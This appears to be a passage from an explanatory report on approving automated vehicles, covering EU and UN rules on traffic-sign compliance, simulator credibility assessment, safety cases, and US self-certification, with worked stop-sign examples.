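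The rules grew out of the New Assessment/Test Method, which had reached its second version by June 2022. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working draft Guidelines and Recommendations concerning Safety Requirements for Automated Driving Systems* (2022) records the method's presentation to the forum. The method combines simulation, track tests, tests on real roads, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of the vehicles in use. The audit examines how the manufacturer finds and corrects faults, and monitoring can reveal faults that no one found earlier.

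The new rules prescribe few exact tests. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that they rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on strict pass and fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance lets manufacturers choose how to apply that standard, as long as they explain their choice (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). The rules also exclude software that keeps learning and changing itself while it drives, according to a law firm's summary (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). Such software could soon make the car on the road different from the one the authority assessed.

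### Signs in the European regulation

The European Union's 2022 regulation uses the same kinds of evidence but gives more detail about the tests. It requires the car to obey the traffic rules of the country where it operates, to respect speed limits, and to detect and respond to signs. These are the main ways in which an authority checks those duties:

| Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Follow speed-limit signs | Road test with several different limits |
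| Give way correctly | Road tests at T-junctions, crossroads and roundabouts |
| Follow signs at roadworks | Road test |
| Obey other traffic rules | The manufacturer's documents, spot checks and general driving on real roads |
| Obey signs in untested conditions | The manufacturer's documents, which can include simulation results |

Stop signs appear in a table of things manufacturers should consider when writing scenarios, but not in the minimum list of physical tests. The junction tests must include "different rights of way", which an authority could satisfy with yield signs and priority roads.

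The regulation also does not specify how many speed-limit signs to test or what pass rate to require, whereas the European road test for speed assistance has a pass mark of 90% of the distance. A vehicle that obeyed all ten signs in a test could still have a failure rate of up to 26%.

The approval rules set numeric limits for giving way. A car with priority should not have to slow down. If heavy traffic makes that impractical, the gap must still leave its driver 1.5 seconds to react and enough room to stop by braking at 3 m/s². At 50 km/h, the driver covers 21 metres while reacting and 32 metres while braking, so the car must be at least 3.8 seconds away. Under the German rule from the first section, one second can be enough. A simulated run in which the ego vehicle clears the junction two seconds before the other car arrives could therefore pass an oracle based on the German rule and fail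 one based on the approval rules.

### How a simulator earns acceptance

The EU regulation allows simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or a real road, but simulation cannot replace the minimum physical tests. Before an authority accepts simulated results, the manufacturer must show in a "simulation handbook" that its tools are credible. A UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, has an annex on the same subject.

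Suppose a manufacturer wants to use simulation to support the claim that, on a dry road in daylight, its car stops before the line at a stop sign from any speed up to 50 km/h. It would work through these steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The handbook describes the claim, its conditions and what the simulator must reproduce, which here includes the camera's view of the sign, the delay before braking and the grip of the tyres. Results from this simulator could not then support a claim about wet roads.
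2. **Judge the stakes.** A car that runs a stop sign can kill someone, so a simulator that supplies most of the evidence needs the full assessment.
3. **Control the versions.** The manufacturer stores each version of the simulator that it used for approval and links every result to one of them. If an engineer corrects the tyre model in May, the runs from April still belong to the old model.
4. **Show competence.** The people who validate the simulator and those who use it need suitable training.
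5. **Document the data.** If the braking model comes from one car with new tyres, the assessor needs to know that.
6. **Check the simulator for errors.** These include programming mistakes and errors from approximate calculation. At 20 steps per second, a car doing 50 km/h moves 0.69 metres between steps, so a crude simulator could misplace the stop by about that much.
7. **Find the most important inputs.** Engineers change the inputs slightly and see which changes affect the stopping point most.
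8. **Compare with physical tests.** The manufacturer chooses measures, such as the share of signs detected and the moment when braking begins, and sets the largest acceptable difference for each.
9. **Estimate the remaining uncertainty.** If it is large, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin to the simulated results.

The last step can rule out a simulator. Suppose the sign comes into view late and the car, braking at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h, stops in 16.1 metres. The track tests leave the braking delay uncertain by 0.1 seconds and the deceleration by 5%. The delay could add 1.4 metres and the weaker braking 0.8, so the real car might stop 2.2 metres beyond the simulated one. The manufacturer could count a simulated stop as safe only if it was at least 2.2 metres before the line. But the German rule requires the car to halt less than one metre from the line, so no simulated run could show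 the real car would meet it in a hard stop. The manufacturer would have to measure the delay and the braking more precisely, or test these stops on a track.

Two of the regulation's other demands are difficult to meet. Simulations with random elements must be exactly repeatable, but in the study of repeated tests, all 220 CARLA scenarios varied at least slightly between runs. The manufacturer must also choose its comparison scenarios so that the simulator will perform equally well in other scenarios. Wagner and colleagues matched simulations to recorded drives but did not establish how far such a match can extend beyond them.

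The credibility assessment covers only the accuracy of the simulation. It would not reveal a faulty requirement such as Tesla's rolling stop, so someone also has to compare the requirement with traffic law.

### Where simulation fits in a safety case

The UN rules bring the evidence together in a safety case, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The manufacturer starts with a broad claim, such as that the car is acceptably safe at stop signs, and divides it into smaller claims that it can support separately. For stop signs, part of the case might look like this:

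| Claim | Main evidence | A possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement matches traffic law | Legal review | It permits a rolling stop |
| Perception finds the sign in time | Real images and road tests, with simulation for rare views | Simulated signs are too clean |
| The planner stops for every sign reported to it | Simulation of many approaches | No test has a stop sign in the middle of a turn |
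| The car stops where the planner intends | Track tests | All the tests took place on dry roads |
| The simulator is accurate enough | Credibility assessment | The comparison left out late braking |
| The manufacturer will discover remaining faults | Monitoring after release | Nobody records violations that cause no crash |

The argument has to explain why these claims together are enough. More evidence for one does not make up for missing evidence for another. A million simulated approaches in which the planner receives the sign as data would strengthen the third claim but not the second.

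Under Regulation No. 185, approval authorities assess whether the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests supports the safety case. Foretellix, which sells testing software, infers in its blog post *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* that manufacturers must either justify a gap in one kind of test or close it with another. Simulated fog could make up for a lack of foggy days on the track, for example, but only if the manufacturer has shown that the camera responds to simulated fog as it does to real fog.

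The EU regulation also calls for a documented safety argument. The authority uses spot checks to establish whether the argument is logical and whether the manufacturer has built the car as it describes. The authority also checks that the test plans cover a reasonable range of scenarios. Even after approval, the manufacturer remains responsible for the safety of the system throughout its life.

### Approval in Europe and self-certification in the United States

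European manufacturers need approval before selling a fully automated vehicle. The 2022 regulation covers vehicles that drive within a predefined area or follow a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves. A special scheme exempts these vehicles from some other vehicle rules but limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU. At that rate, a company would need more than two and a half years to register as many vehicles as Waymo recalled in June 2026.

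The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step toward lifting this limit, but only for automated parking. It added tests for parking systems, including one of yielding at junctions, and capped their speed at 30 km/h. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for these tests.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. These standards cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lights and airbags, and include no test of whether driving software obeys a stop sign. NHTSA can investigate defects once the vehicles are in use. It asked Waymo for its school-bus simulations only after the company's cars had driven past stopped school buses. A European authority would review a manufacturer's simulation evidence before approving the car.

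The UN's adoption of the global regulation did not change US law. In January 2026, NHTSA used its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) to ask for public comments on whether the draft's tests were feasible, whether they conflicted with US standards and how they might affect innovation. NHTSA explains that each party to the 1998 agreement should begin its own process for incorporating all or part of the text, and that a country that decides it cannot must give its reasons in writing. Until the United States completes that process, the UN text does not require American manufacturers to submit a safety case.

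European manufacturers also have reporting duties after approval. They must immediately report crashes in which someone needs medical treatment, an airbag deploys or the damage exceeds a threshold. If they change the system to fix a newly discovered, significant safety problem, they must report the change within a month, a rule that would probably cover a fix like Waymo's. But the list of events to report doesn't include traffic violations without a crash. The annual report must show that the system still meets its requirements, including the duty to obey traffic law. Because it uses totals per hour or kilometre, an authority might never learn that a car ran a particular stop sign.

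### Too much trust or too many tests?

Under the EU regulation, manufacturers define the operational design domain, the acceptance criteria, most of the scenarios and the tolerance for differences between simulation and reality. The authority then assesses these choices. It can order extra tests and inspect confidential analyses at the manufacturer's offices, but outside researchers have no such right. Because anyone could use the LGSVL simulator, Li and colleagues were able to discover that its simulated car braked too well. A similar fault in a manufacturer's private simulator might go unnoticed unless the authority's staff knew where to look.

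The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, supports the UN rules, but its advocacy director describes them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the start of an evolving framework rather than the definitive validation of the technology.

Authorities could rely less on manufacturers' choices if they had their own detailed list of traffic rules to test. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* summarises a Chinese method that combines simulation, closed-site tests and real-road tests, with 12 driving tasks and 398 criteria. Such a list would make it harder to leave out stop signs, but the authority would still have to decide how many successful trials each criterion needs.

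The argument for fewer physical tests is that they are slow, and that delaying a safe car also leads to deaths. Fremont's team needed half a day just to set up one track scenario. By Waymo's own figures, its fleet has roughly 50 fewer injury crashes a month than human drivers would, so delaying a similar fleet by a month could mean 50 more. But this benefit depends on the new fleet being as safe as Waymo's, which the authority doesn't yet know when it decides on approval.

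The EU's minimum tests are too few to establish how reliably a car obeys signs. They are more useful as an independent check for large errors, such as brakes that work much better in simulation than on a road. Removing them would save some time but make the authority rely more on the manufacturer's handbook.

The UN forum is discussing whether to let manufacturers use virtual tests instead of physical ones in its vehicle regulations. The United Kingdom and the European Commission have made a proposal based on Regulation No. 185, and the carmakers' association OICA has presented its own approach, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The participants have not yet agreed on what qualifications the authorities need, how credible a simulator must be and how large the safety margins should be. The 2.2-metre margin in the stop-sign example came from the manufacturer's own estimates of delay and braking.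 If those estimates were too optimistic, an authority that no longer ran a physical test could approve a car that stops beyond the line.
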